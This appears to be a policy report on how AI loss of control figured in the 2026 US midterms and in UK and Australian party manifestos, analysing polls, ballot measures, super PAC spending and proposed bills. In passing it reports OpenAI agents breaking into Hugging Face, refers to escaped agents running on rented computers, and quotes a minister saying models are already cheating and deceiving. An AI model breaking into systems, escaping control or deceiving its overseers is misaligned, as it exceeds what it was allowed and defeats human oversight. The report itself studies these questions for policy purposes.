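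Sanders and El-Sayed both started with data centres and later called for a halt to frontier AI development, so for them the near-term issue did not crowd out loss of control. But both called for the halt after the Hugging Face break-in, which may have influenced them more than anything they had learned from data centres. Abbott and Rogers also called for pauses on data centre construction, but neither is known to have proposed a measure against loss of control. Ocasio-Cortez had the strictest data centre bill in the House but would not comment on halting AI development.

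There is also no clear case of a near-term promise displacing a stronger one. The candidates who went no further than data centres might have said nothing about frontier models anyway, and some may have taken up AI policy only because of an angry meeting about a building site. The distraction argument will be easier to judge in 2027, when the winners have to choose which bills to spend time on.

Legislators who want both could write the rules to overlap. A state could require any company applying to build a data centre to be able to cut off a model's access, as in El-Sayed's October plan, and to have this tested before the site opens. This would fit into the existing permit process, and the council or agency that checks the water supply could require proof that the cutoff works.

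## What polls and the midterm results show about voters

Candidates in 2026 talked far more about data centres than about AI systems that people can't stop. Polls suggest that candidates judged voters' priorities fairly well, but that many more people worry about losing control of AI than the campaign implied. There is less evidence on whether voters rank the issue above others than on whether they worry about it, and less still on whether it affects their vote.

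### Worry about human control

The AP-NORC poll is the most useful on control because it used a panel recruited by random sampling and asked about control directly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported interviews with 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. AI was developing too fast according to 64% of adults (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and too slowly according to only 8%.

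About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These figures are very high, but the questions were easy to agree with because respondents did not have to say what they would give up in return. "Human control" can also mean several things, from a shutdown switch to a doctor who can overrule an AI's diagnosis.

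Comparing priorities within the poll is more informative. About half of adults gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Competition with China is Trump's main reason for not slowing down, so the public's priorities differ from his. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China, but both parties' supporters gave similar answers on human control.

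Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom AP interviewed for the story, said his biggest concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*. A pollster could count him as worried about both jobs and losing control of AI, but a candidate seeking his vote would probably talk about jobs first.

The CBS News poll *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, used wording closer to loss of control. It found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That position is closer to pre-release review or an agreed pace than to the immediate pause in the Sanders and Casar bill.

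The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence at the end of September, defining it as AI that outdoes people at almost any mental task, from scientific research to planning a strategy or persuading others. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The definition doesn't mention danger, so it did not push people towards opposition as much as it might have. But many respondents had probably never thought about the subject, and a different definition could easily move the result by several points.

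All three polls date from September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Some of the worry may fade as these events leave the news, but some of it is older. Among Americans under 30, 55% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 31% in 2021, according to newsroomamerica.com's *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026).

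### What sponsors ask

Advocates paid for several of the polls that politicians quote. Alex Bores's new organisation commissioned a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that voters of both parties thought the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few people would choose the billionaires, so the result is weak evidence of which laws voters want.

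The sponsor does not seem to have inflated every result. Half of the voters in Bores's poll said AI was moving too fast, well below AP-NORC's 64%. AI also came last on the poll's list of 13 issues that voters said they cared about, which was awkward for a group trying to make AI an election issue.

After the election, the advocacy group Climate Power published a survey by Hart Research. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points, whereas neither party had led in August. They also said, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and Republicans put data centres ahead of the American people. That question is worded much like an attack ad, and voters could easily agree with it just to express their dislike of Trump.

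The 21-point lead is more useful, but it needs to be compared with Democrats' leads on other issues. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reported that voters in NBC's exit polls preferred Democrats on almost every issue. Voters who had already decided to support Democrats may have trusted them on data centres too.

### From under 1% to 56%

Polls gave wildly different answers about how much AI mattered in the election, mostly because they asked in different ways.

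| Poll | What voters did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Named their most important issue freely | Under 0.5% said AI or data centres |
| New York Times/Siena, battleground states, October | Named their most important issue | Under 1% said AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Picked the most important problem facing the country | 3% picked AI |
| NBC News, October | Picked the most important issue facing the country | 3% picked AI data centres |
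| Exit poll, 3 November | Said how much AI and data centres affected their vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

The Siena and Reuters figures come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and the NBC figure comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The economy came first in the national Siena poll with 22%.

The 56% appeared in many places after the election, which makes it look better supported than it is. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cited it from the BBC, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) attributed it to NBC's exit poll. CBS also reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. American networks have long shared an exit poll, so all of these figures probably come from the same interviews.

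The 3% and 56% figures are compatible because a voter can have only one most important issue but may call several things major factors. Hiscott and Hendrycks noted that more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than cited AI. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one question, so voters angry about their electricity bills and voters afraid of rogue agents would have given the same answer.

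A group of 3% could still decide a close race if its members would otherwise have split evenly or stayed at home. Brad Carson of Public First argued that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when there are few of them. Hashim and colleagues pointed out that AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground poll, although it had affected almost nobody's vote in the previous election.

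The group of voters who care most about loss of control, however, must be smaller than that. NBC asked only about data centres, and the 3% in the Reuters poll includes people worried about jobs, children and bills. In a poll of 1,000 voters, 3% is 30 people. If a third of them cared most about loss of control, the pollster would have found ten, too few to describe as a group.

### Data centres on the ballot

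Local ballot measures are the best evidence on data centres, because people voted on the buildings rather than on a party. Voters in ten states voted against the industry in 40 of 41 measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio, according to Gage. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Reason counted two industry wins, which barely changes the overall result.

Measures tend to appear where opponents have already organised, so these places may not be typical. But in May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek.

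It is less clear whether this changed how they voted. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising also tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis that Reason cited. Reason suggested that Democrats had less of a contrast to offer because Republican candidates had turned against data centres as well. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try the issue, which would make the results of those who ran the ads look worse even if the ads helped.

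Democrats whose platforms included opposition to data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Those victories will affect data centre construction whether or not the issue caused them.

### The super PACs' records

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Gage, using a different tracker, puts the total at $72.3 million. Most of the money went to primaries and safe seats. An Intercept analysis from late October found that only 5% of direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

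Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, made its biggest bet on a competitive race in South Carolina, where its affiliates spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The table lists the general-election candidates Gage names for the two large networks, but leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future won.

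| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost; Pete Ricketts won |

These candidates ran in 12 races. Party predicts the result in 11 of them, since every Democrat in the table won and every Republican except Ricketts lost. If we predict that Public First's candidates win and Leading the Future's lose, we get eight right. We could get nine by counting Moskowitz's race as a success for the network that backed him, but we use eight because that would change the rule after seeing the result.

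Florida's 25th district is the most informative case because the networks backed opposing candidates. Leading the Future, which wanted lighter rules, supported Moskowitz, a Democrat, and Public First supported Singer, a Republican. Moskowitz won, but his party may have contributed to the result.

The networks' advertising makes their records even harder to interpret. Their television and digital ads largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). A voter who saw an ad about immigration and then voted for the candidate in it had not expressed a view on AI, whoever paid for the ad.

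Two smaller groups did campaign on AI, and all their general-election targets lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six Republicans, and Guardrails Alliance opposed four Republicans and a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California. Gage describes this as "11 for 11", but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten targets. She also warns that most were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. Gomez's defeat is the only one this can't explain, and one race is weak evidence.

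The midterm results show that candidates could call for AI regulation, attract the industry's opposition and still win, and that a Republican such as Graham could lose despite industry money. They don't show that supporting regulation gained anyone votes, because most of the Democrats who won would probably have won anyway.

### Testing the claim about AI boosters

Newsweek drew a stronger conclusion from its scorecard of AI sceptics and boosters in Congress, writing that the lawmakers most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose. By the day after the election, it had counted 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats, 13 of them boosters.

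That follows only if boosters were more common among the losers than among House Republicans in general. No published figure for the overall share is known, so the table uses several assumed values. The last column shows the chance of finding at least 13 boosters among 15 House Republicans picked at random.

| Boosters among all House Republicans | Expected among 15 losers | Chance of 13 or more |
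| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7.5 | 0.4% |
| 60% | 9 | 3% |
| 70% | 10.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 12 | 40% |

Newsweek's result would be very surprising if half of House Republicans were boosters, but ordinary if 80% were. The party's averages suggest the higher figure is closer. Republicans in Congress leaned towards the boosters on data centres and averaged 4.4 out of 5 on national security. We can't work out the exact share from an average, since a few extreme scores can pull it up, but 50% seems too low.

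Even if the share were low, the members who lost would need to be compared with Republicans who kept their seats in equally close districts, because most of the losses were in competitive districts. If those Republicans were boosters just as often, being a booster made no visible difference.

Newsweek also counted early, and Democrats went on to flip more than 40 House seats, though some had no incumbent running. Juan Ciscomani of Arizona and Tom Barrett of Michigan, for example, lost but are not among Newsweek's 13. They may have been the two losers who were not boosters, or their races may have been decided too late for Newsweek to include.

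The Senate figures are weaker still. Newsweek wrote that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. It seems to have reached 60% by adding Graham, whom it included because of donations supporting her, not because of her score.

The national swing is the simplest explanation for most of the defeats. NBC projected at least 258 House seats for the Democrats, their largest total since 1993, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). If the gap between the parties moved eight points towards Democrats everywhere, a Republican who had won by five points would lose by three, whatever he thought about AI. Evidence of an AI effect would have to show that AI boosters lost more ground than other Republicans in similar districts, but Newsweek compared only who won and lost.

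The scorecard is even less useful on loss of control. Data centres were the only subject that clearly divided the parties, so if voters did punish boosters, they more likely did so over data centres than over the boosters' views on whether anyone could shut down a rogue model.

### What remains for loss of control

An experiment could measure the effect of a candidate's position much better than election results can. Researchers would show voters pairs of invented candidates, vary each candidate's party and policies at random, and ask which one they preferred. If candidates won 52% of choices when they promised a pause on frontier AI and 50% when they did not, the promise would have raised their support by two percentage points. Reliably detecting an effect that small would require roughly 10,000 choices with the promise and 10,000 without it, though each voter could make several. No published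 experiment of this kind on loss of control is known from the 2026 campaign.

The evidence from actual campaigns is anecdotal. Abdul El-Sayed won in Michigan after calling for a halt to frontier AI development. But Curi reported that he also campaigned on AI as a matter of jobs and affordability, so his win can't be credited to his call for a halt. A campaign ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. There is no way to know how many votes it changed without a similar race where nobody ran such an ad.

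Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) thought in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI had probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and the sense that government serves the wealthy. Both judgements fit the polls. They also suggest that AI matters most to voters when it is part of a complaint about money or power. Researchers rarely describe loss of control in those terms.

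Voters nevertheless elected a Congress in which many members have expressed concern about catastrophic risk from AI. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking that risk seriously. An AI model did the initial grading, and Amram checked the grades for nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. Catastrophic risk also includes misuse, so fewer than 162 members may have discussed losing control of AI.

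These members have some freedom in how they respond, because voters do not clearly trust one party more than the other on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. A member who supports shutdown switches or inspections is unlikely to face public opposition, but few people may notice.

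## Party manifestos outside the United States, 2024 to 2026

American candidates mostly choose their own positions on AI, and a US party platform does little to bind them. A manifesto matters more in a parliamentary system because the party that wrote it may control both the government and the legislature. If a promised law on frontier AI doesn't pass, a US president can blame a hostile Congress, but a British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can't blame Parliament. By convention, even the unelected House of Lords doesn't block a bill that carries out a manifesto promise.

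Manifestos are not legally binding. In Germany and the Netherlands, parties usually govern in coalitions and have to trade some of their promises for their partners' support. Britain is therefore the best test of whether parties keep their promises. In 2024, Labour promised to regulate the most powerful AI models, then won a majority of more than 170 seats. By December 2026 it had passed no such law, and its business secretary was arguing against one.

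### The British manifestos of 2024

In a sentence quoted by Computer Weekly, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour made clear which companies it wanted to regulate, but not what they would have to do.

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman before the election, had been more specific. He wanted companies to report plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, to test those models under independent oversight and to protect them against theft. Labour also intended to make voluntary safety commitments legally binding and have companies release their safety data, according to Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*. But the dangers Kyle named were misinformation, election interference and terrorists building weapons,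 all forms of misuse. Labour's manifesto is at step 2 of the four-step scale because it called for safety in general terms without mentioning loss of control.

The governing Conservatives preferred voluntary arrangements. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, leading developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test frontier models before public use, while existing regulators dealt with AI in their own industries. In their manifesto, the Conservatives offered money for computing power and for research into the safe use of AI. Months earlier, they had hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration there that mentioned "unintended issues of control", but they did not campaign on this danger.

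The Liberal Democrats wanted common international standards for testing, monitoring and auditing AI. The Green Party of England and Wales wanted to coordinate with other countries on a precautionary approach to AI's future risks. *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, a comparison on the political science blog The Loop, recommended these two parties to voters who cared most about ethical and inclusive AI, and the Conservatives to those who wanted freer innovation. Audits and precaution could both help people keep control of AI, but neither party said so.

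All four manifestos reach step 2. Labour's proposal would have constrained frontier developers the most, because it targeted those companies and would have been compulsory.

The parties' promises on children and work were more concrete. Labour said it would build on the Online Safety Act, which already regulated social media companies, and the Conservatives said they would ban phones in schools by law. The Greens wanted to protect workers' rights when AI changed their working conditions.

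In 2025 Parliament carried out the deepfake half of Labour's pledge by making it a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent. That law was easier to write than one for the companies in the other half of the pledge, because it forbids a specific act by people British police can usually reach. The companies are mostly American, and a rule against losing control of a model has to apply before anyone has done anything wrong.

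### How Labour's promise faded

The new Labour government repeated its intention to regulate the most powerful models in the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's legislative plans. Neither the speech nor its briefing notes gave details, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Andy Burnham, who has since become prime minister, has not introduced a bill either.

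In autumn 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

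This argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to have committed a crime, and it can avoid the problem by buying licences. The shortage of data centres may not last either, because the same Labour manifesto promised to remove planning barriers to building them. Neither obstacle would stop a model trained abroad from escaping onto computers in Britain.

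In October, the government did add a clause to a cyber security bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). If Parliament passes the clause and ministers use it to test whether models can evade control, Labour will have kept part of its promise by other means. But ministers would not have to use it, and a foreign company with few assets in Britain could refuse to cooperate.

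On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, concluded that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps. Ministers had no legal power to access models or halt their deployment, companies had no duty to report incidents, and there were too few controls on training, containment and use inside a company. The report named loss of control among the risks and recommended a way to fill each gap. Its proposals are much more specific than any of the three parties' manifestos, though they don't commit any party to vote for them.

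Burnham then spoke about loss of control more directly than his party had in 2024. On 30 November he told senior MPs that "humans have to remain in control of this technology", according to the transcript that the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) warned him that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, but said that this was highly uncertain.

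He wants other countries to agree on four guardrails during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
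- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham suggested that the experts could work inside the AI companies, as the evaluators in the SAFE AI draft would. His plan reaches step 3 because it includes incident reports and independent checks but sets no trigger or penalty. In 2024 Labour promised binding rules but did not mention loss of control. Burnham prioritized control, but so far he has only asked companies to cooperate.

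Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a British law could leave the country without access to the most advanced models. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reported that he also rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Officials feared that if a new regulator were created, the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American models, which their developers grant voluntarily.

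Some laws do carry the risk Reynolds described. Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union, so a slow approval process might lead companies to release models there late or not at all. But a duty to report escapes would hardly delay a release. California already requires some incident reports, though it has more leverage because several leading developers are based there. Byrne thinks Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. It could also pass a law that takes effect only once enough other countries pass similar ones, which would answer Reynolds's objection that no country can do this alone.

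### The ControlAI campaign

The campaign group ControlAI is trying to hold Labour to its promise. In December 2024 it began offering members of both Houses of Parliament private briefings on the risk of extinction and asking them to publicly support binding regulation. It reported 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses.

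Supporters of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. The statement is easy for a Labour MP to sign because the party's manifesto already promises this regulation. Supporters include the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and the former Labour minister Anneliese Dodds. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, as leading the effort.

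ControlAI also wrote a bill, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, two weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced theirs in Congress. It would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. It would also monitor and restrict systems that might lead to it, and have the government seek an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). These measures put Sobel at step 3 or higher, depending on the penalties. Bills without government backing rarely become law, and MPs often introduce them to draw attention to an issue.

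More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said the bill was not the right approach. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) listed Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians among the signatories. The Commons was due to debate the bill on 13 November, and there is no known vote on it.

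Fewer people signed the letter than the statement, possibly because some supporters of regulation oppose a ban, or because the organisers had little time to collect names. They dated the letter three days after Sobel introduced the bill. The number of former ministers who signed is easier to explain, because serving ministers must support government policy or resign. That rule made it harder for the politicians with the most power to act on the letter to sign it.

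ControlAI also advised on an amendment that would let the government order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI says more than ten MPs support it. Like El-Sayed's order to cloud operators, this power could stop copies of an escaped agent on rented computers, but only on those in Britain. Shutting down a whole data centre would also cut off every hospital or bank that used it, so ministers would need to be able to target part of a site.

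All this activity comes from individual members, and none of the main British parties is known to have adopted a position on superintelligence. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, has probably come closest. Its MP Ben Lake led the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber on 19 November and said his party was at the forefront of the issue (Davies 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Lake wants binding rules for the most powerful systems, limits on developing superintelligence and an international agreement, which puts him at step 3. Plaid Cymru has only a handful of MPs, so its support can't decide whether a law passes.

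### Australia's candidate survey

Before Australia's May 2025 election, the campaign Australians for AI Safety asked parties and candidates about two policies: a national AI safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, according to *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*.

The campaign gave the Greens a "yes". It gave Labor, which was in government, and the opposition Coalition a question mark each, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Greens' answer belongs at step 2. An AI Act could require a model to shut down on command, but "high-risk AI" can also mean software that screens job applicants, and a party could support the Act with only such software in mind.

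Labor won the election and announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, six months after giving no clear answer on whether it supported one. The lack of a clear answer was therefore a poor guide to what Labor would do. According to the Australian Government, the institute's work includes technical assessments, research and cooperation with other countries. Labor had also given no clear answer on an AI Act with mandatory guardrails, and none is known to have followed.

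By July 2026, Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, was describing loss of control without using the term. He said that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, welcomed the new institute but called for more ambition. The institute is still a step 2 measure because it tests models but has no power to stop one.

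Labor had already gone much further to protect children online. Under a law it passed in 2024, social media companies must keep under-16s from having accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Labor has not proposed a similar age limit, duty or penalty for frontier AI.

### The German Greens and the other elections

In December 2026 the German Greens debated a motion on AI at a party congress in Berlin, though decisions made there are not an election manifesto. The party wants the European Union to invest €100 billion in AI infrastructure, and members who asked for ecological conditions lost, according to Schulze's *Grüne wollen europäischen Ausbau von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Grüne wollen KI-Debatte anführen* (2026) reports that the party wants to shape European AI rather than slow it down.

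An amendment that members circulated beforehand, Schachenmayr's *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03*, was also about data centres. It proposed limiting new ones to 25 megawatts and stopping construction of any that ran on fossil fuels. The Greens' motion acknowledged that AI can replace human work and overshadow human abilities, a concern more about jobs and dignity than about control. Their investment plan does not place them on the scale.

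The table compares the manifestos and survey answers with what the same parties offered on jobs or children.

| Party and election | Closest position to loss of control | Same party on jobs or children | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour, UK 2024 | Binding regulation of the most powerful models' developers | Stronger online safety rules | 2 |
| Conservatives, UK 2024 | Research into safe AI | Ban on phones in schools | 2 |
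| Liberal Democrats, UK 2024 | International standards for tests and audits | Grants for adults to retrain | 2 |
| Greens, England and Wales 2024 | Precaution and international coordination | Protection for workers when AI changes their jobs | 2 |
| Greens, Australia 2025 | Safety institute and mandatory guardrails | Free university and vocational training | 2 |
| Labor, Australia 2025 | No clear answer to the survey | Social media ban for under-16s | Not placed |

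In both countries, the parties' election promises were general, and individual politicians such as Burnham, Lake and Charlton later made clearer statements about control. Similarly, in the United States, a few Democrats in Congress went well beyond their party's 2024 platform.

Two countries are a narrow basis for a wider claim, especially as both are English-speaking and have active campaigns on AI safety. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and New Zealand have all held national elections since the start of 2025. This report does not establish any party's position on loss of control in those elections, or the position of any candidate for France's presidency in 2027. The absence of these parties and candidates from the table is not evidence that they said nothing on the subject.

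The British manifestos and the Australian survey came out more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they can't show how parties would respond to that incident. New Zealand voted in November 2026, so its manifestos are a better test of whether the incident changed what parties promise. Britain's next general election isn't due until 2029. By then, Labour will have to decide whether to repeat its promise of binding regulation, drop it or explain why it needed other countries to act first.
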